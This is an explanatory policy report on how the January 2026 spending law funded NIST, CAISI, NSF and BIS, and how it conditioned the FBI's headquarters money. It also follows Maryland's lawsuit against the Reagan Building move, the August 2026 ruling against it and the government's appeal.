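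## What became law in January 2026 and what a court decided in August

The Senate never passed S. 2354 as a separate bill. The bill's AI funding became law in January 2026, in different amounts, as part of the three-bill agreement, H.R. 6938. The agreement also put a condition on the FBI's headquarters money, but the condition was much weaker than the amendment that had stalled S. 2354 on 10 July 2025.

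### From the Senate floor to the final agreement

At the end of July 2025, Collins was assembling a package of spending bills around the House's military construction and veterans bill. On 30 July, Van Hollen filed an amendment to the package. The Congressional Record's *SA 3126* (2025) would have frozen the FBI's construction money for a new headquarters until the bureau gave both Appropriations Committees a security assessment "for review and approval." The assessment would have had to set out the steps and costs of reaching Facility Security Level 5, the highest level in the federal standard. The inspectors general of the Justice Department and GSA would also have had to comment on it.

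This demand was milder than the one of 10 July. It didn't mention Greenbelt, so the FBI could have moved to the Reagan Building if its assessment satisfied the committees. It also addressed Murkowski's concern about the unfinished security review. The word "approval" was its weak point, because an administration can argue that a committee's refusal doesn't bind it. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can override the executive branch only by passing a law.

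The amendment never came to a vote. The headquarters dispute kept the CJS bill out of the package the Senate passed on 1 August.

The House Appropriations Committee approved its own bill, H.R. 5342, in September. It provided much less for research, with about $7 billion for NSF compared with $9 billion in the Senate version. The two chambers had not agreed by 1 October. A 43-day government shutdown followed, then a stopgap funding bill that ran to 30 January. The House passed H.R. 6938 on 8 January 2026 and the Senate passed it on 15 January. President Trump signed it on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year it funded.

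### The final sums

The Senate Appropriations Committee put the CJS part of the act at $78.0 billion, $1.7 billion less than it had approved in July. The reduction was uneven across the AI agencies, and two of them gained funding.

| Millions of dollars | Senate committee, July 2025 | Final act | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, total | 1,604.5 | 1,847 | +243 |
| NIST research | 1,006.6 | 1,250 | +243 |
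| CAISI | 6 | up to 10 | up to +4 |
| NSF | 9,000 | 8,750 | −250 |
| BIS | 211 | 235 | +24 |

All of NIST's $243 million gain over the Senate's bill went to research, but a good part of it was probably for earmarks rather than NIST's own laboratories. The July bill contained only senators' earmarks, and House members usually add their own when the chambers negotiate.

The January law provided $250 million less for NSF than the Senate bill. Research funding stayed at $7.18 billion, so AI research grants had to compete for the same total as under the committee's plan. Education funding was about $60 million lower, at $938 million.

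BIS got $44 million more than in 2025, over twice the increase the committee had approved, but $68 million less than the president had requested. At least $10 million of the increase was for enforcing export licenses for semiconductors whose users are in China. The committee's summary gives the example of the Nvidia H200, an AI chip that Trump announced in December 2025 Nvidia could sell to approved Chinese customers. Licensed sales add an enforcement task that a ban doesn't have, because someone has to check that the chips stay with the approved buyer. The negotiators were more specific than the committee, which in July had only urged the Commerce Department to balance commerce and security.

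### What "up to" means for CAISI

The agreement gave NIST at least $55 million for AI work, of which up to $10 million was for CAISI. NIST could therefore comply by giving CAISI $2 million and spending $53 million on other AI research.

CAISI may not have done better than it would have under the Senate's plan. The committee had offered less money, but as a fixed sum that NIST could not cut much without notifying Congress. The law instead set a ceiling of $10 million, which makes it hard to say what counts as a cut. NIST's leaders would probably treat that figure as roughly what Congress wanted, but the wording would let them spend less.

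Even if NIST spent the full $10 million on the center, that would be less than 40 percent of IFP's cost estimate for a limited version of the center's work.

### What happened to the committee's instructions

In CJS agreements, the joint explanatory statement normally includes a rule that instructions in the earlier committee reports carry the same weight as the statement itself unless the statement contradicts them. Negotiators can then leave hundreds of paragraphs alone and write only about the points they want to change. Under this rule, a direction to NIST to prioritize tests for catastrophic risks still applies if the statement doesn't mention it, but the $6 million for CAISI does not, because the agreement set a different sum.

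The rule also put the committee's deadlines into effect, counted from the date the bill became law. Under instructions that carried over unchanged, NSF's briefing on its AI computing pilot was due by 23 April 2026, and the Commerce Department's framework for rewarding export-control whistleblowers was due by 23 May.

The bill is harder to credit for CAISI's testing. The center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek at the end of September 2025, when the Senate's direction to assess Chinese models was still part of an unfinished bill. The White House had asked for such evaluations in its AI Action Plan that July. Even earlier, in August 2024, the center, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models for testing before their public release.

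The committee was mostly endorsing work that was already under way, and CAISI would very likely have tested Chinese models without the bill.

### The condition on the FBI's money

Section 222 of the act bars the FBI from committing any more of certain funds until it submits "the contracted and completed architectural and engineering plan" for its new headquarters to both Appropriations Committees. The committees may review the plan, but the section gives them no power to reject it.

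In six months, Van Hollen had gone from a ban on every site except Greenbelt to a requirement that the FBI submit its design. His office's statement, *Van Hollen Statement on Senate Passage of Commerce, Justice, Science, & Related*, called this "an important step to reassert Congress's oversight role" and said that the plan had to include a security plan. Section 222 doesn't use the term "security plan", but it requires the FBI to put classified portions in a classified annex, and a finished design for an FBI headquarters would presumably cover security.

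The freeze also had gaps. It applied to the reprogrammed headquarters money from the 2016 and 2017 acts, which is at most $503 million of the FBI's $555 million, and to none of GSA's $844 million. (GSA had told the committees that it would not commit its share until they approved the transfer.)

Still, the condition could cause a long delay. The FBI said in its notice of 1 July 2025 that "security and renovation costs are still being assessed," so the design was far from finished, and the FBI could not use the frozen money to pay the architects.

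### Maryland's lawsuit

Maryland and Prince George's County had already sued before Trump signed the act. They filed on 6 November 2025 in the federal district court in Maryland, where the case went to Judge Theodore Chuang. They challenged the FBI's and GSA's decisions to choose the Reagan Building and the FBI's reprogramming of the $555 million. They relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act, under which courts set aside agency decisions that violate a statute or lack a reasoned explanation.

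In February 2026 they asked Chuang to decide the case without a trial, arguing that the relevant facts were undisputed and that the question was what the spending laws required. The Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026) starts from the two 2022 laws that limited GSA to the three suburban sites. They argued that the FBI's selection was also invalid because Congress had told GSA to choose and had given the FBI no power to do so.

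The argument about the money followed from this. A court judges an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, and the FBI's only reason for reprogramming the $555 million was to move into the Reagan Building. If the move was illegal, the FBI had no valid reason for the reprogramming.

Maryland had a second argument about $323 million of the total, the part that the 2017 act reserved for the new consolidated headquarters. The FBI had cited section 505 of an earlier spending act as its authority to reprogram the money. But that section only adds a requirement to notify Congress, and notice doesn't make an otherwise illegal change legal.

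The motion also mentions that GSA, when drawing up its shortlist in 2014, considered a site it already controlled in Suitland, Maryland. The official in charge rejected it, citing the difficulty of converting an existing federal facility to meet the FBI's security and other needs. The Reagan Building plan would also convert an existing federal facility.

Congress had just passed section 222, which mentioned the July reprogramming and set a condition for spending the money, so the government could argue that Congress had accepted the plan. The Maryland Attorney General's Office answered that courts strongly presume that Congress does not repeal a law by implication. If the FBI and GSA could obey both the old law and the new one, both remain in force. They could do so by choosing one of the three sites and then submitting a design for it. This seems right, especially as section 222 refers only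 to the FBI's "new headquarters building" and doesn't say where it is.

### The government's defense

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Maryland v. Patel*, the government replied in March that Congress had neither approved GSA's proposal for Greenbelt nor provided enough money to move the headquarters. It also argued that the reprogramming complied with every restriction in law and was not the kind of final decision a court can review.

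At a hearing on 17 June, the government's lawyers said that Congress had never meant GSA's choice among the three sites to be final, according to *Trump Admin Says GSA Was Free To Ditch Greenbelt Site* (Foretek, 2026). This argument has some force, because a law that tells an agency to pick a site doesn't obviously forbid it to change its mind later. But it would help the government more if GSA had switched from Greenbelt to Landover or Springfield, because a power to reconsider the choice among three sites doesn't include a power to add a fourth.

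The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee set the original suburban requirements in 2011. It approved GSA's Reagan Building prospectus in the fall of 2025, according to Government Executive, but one committee's approval can't amend a statute.

The government's argument about the remedy was a bigger problem for Maryland. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show that a ruling in its favor would probably repair its injury. The government said that the FBI had no plans to reconsider Greenbelt, so blocking the move to the Reagan Building would leave the bureau in the Hoover Building indefinitely and Maryland would gain nothing by winning. It added that a Republican Congress was likely to oppose the Greenbelt project.

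### The ruling of 17 August

Chuang ruled for Maryland and the county in a 47-page opinion. On the choice of site, he relied on the wording of the 2022 laws, which he said "preclude the GSA from choosing a different site, such as the Reagan Building." He therefore found both selection decisions illegal.

He did not think the 2026 act had changed this. He wrote that the act does not specifically mention a headquarters in the Reagan Building and "contains no language approving of it." He also noted that the FBI had not submitted an architectural and engineering plan, which was the one condition Congress had set in January.

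Chuang struck down the reprogramming because the FBI had moved the money in the mistaken belief that the law let it and GSA choose the Reagan Building. That ruling covered the whole $555 million, so he did not decide whether the 2017 act separately protected the $323 million. He also did not decide whether the agencies had adequately explained their choice of building.

On the remedy, he found that reinstating Greenbelt would make the project significantly more likely to go ahead. He could not say there was "no realistic possibility" of a headquarters there, partly because the membership and priorities of the congressional committees are "not static." This is probably the most vulnerable part of the opinion. Congress has not provided the money Greenbelt needs and the FBI does not want to move there, and appeal judges could find the chance of that changing too speculative. But Maryland's loss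 was concrete, since in July 2025 it no longer had the winning site or an agency preparing to acquire the land, as it had in 2023.

Chuang described the harm as the loss of long-term economic benefits to the community. County Executive Aisha Braveboy, an interested party, estimated these at more than 7,500 jobs and $4 billion in added output, The Banner reported. The county would get the benefits only if the government built the headquarters.

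Cooper (2026) reported in *Judge blocks Trump administration from moving FBI headquarters to DC office building* that the injunction stops the administration from moving the FBI to the Reagan Building, renovating the building for it or repurposing funds. The injunction therefore covers GSA as well as the FBI, whereas Van Hollen's amendment of 10 July would not have covered GSA.

Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, said in his office's *Attorney General Brown on Victory in Lawsuit to Restore FBI Headquarters Project* that the court had "cleared the path back to Greenbelt." The ruling did remove the legal obstacle, but Chuang did not order anyone to build there, and the FBI can obey the injunction by staying where it is.

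The FBI responded that the court had "chosen to impermissibly intervene for political reasons" and that the bureau would "continue the best course of action to meet the needs of law enforcement." It repeated the argument that the administration was saving taxpayers money. Even if the Reagan Building is cheaper, that argument doesn't rebut the ruling, because the 2022 laws contain no exception for a cheaper site.

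### The appeal

The government appealed two days later, on 19 August, to the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit. A losing party can appeal an injunction at once, but otherwise it normally has to wait for a final judgment on all the claims, and Chuang had decided only three of the six. On 29 October he removed any doubt about the appeal by entering final judgment on those three claims and pausing the others until the appeal is over. The government filed a second notice of appeal on 2 November, and the Fourth Circuit combined the two cases on 13 November.

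The district court's docket showed no stay of the injunction as of 1 December 2026, so the block on the Reagan Building appears to remain in force. Even if the government wins on appeal, Chuang could still rule for Maryland on the $323 million, which is the subject of one of the three paused claims. He could not do so if the Fourth Circuit decides that Maryland and the county had no right to sue at all.
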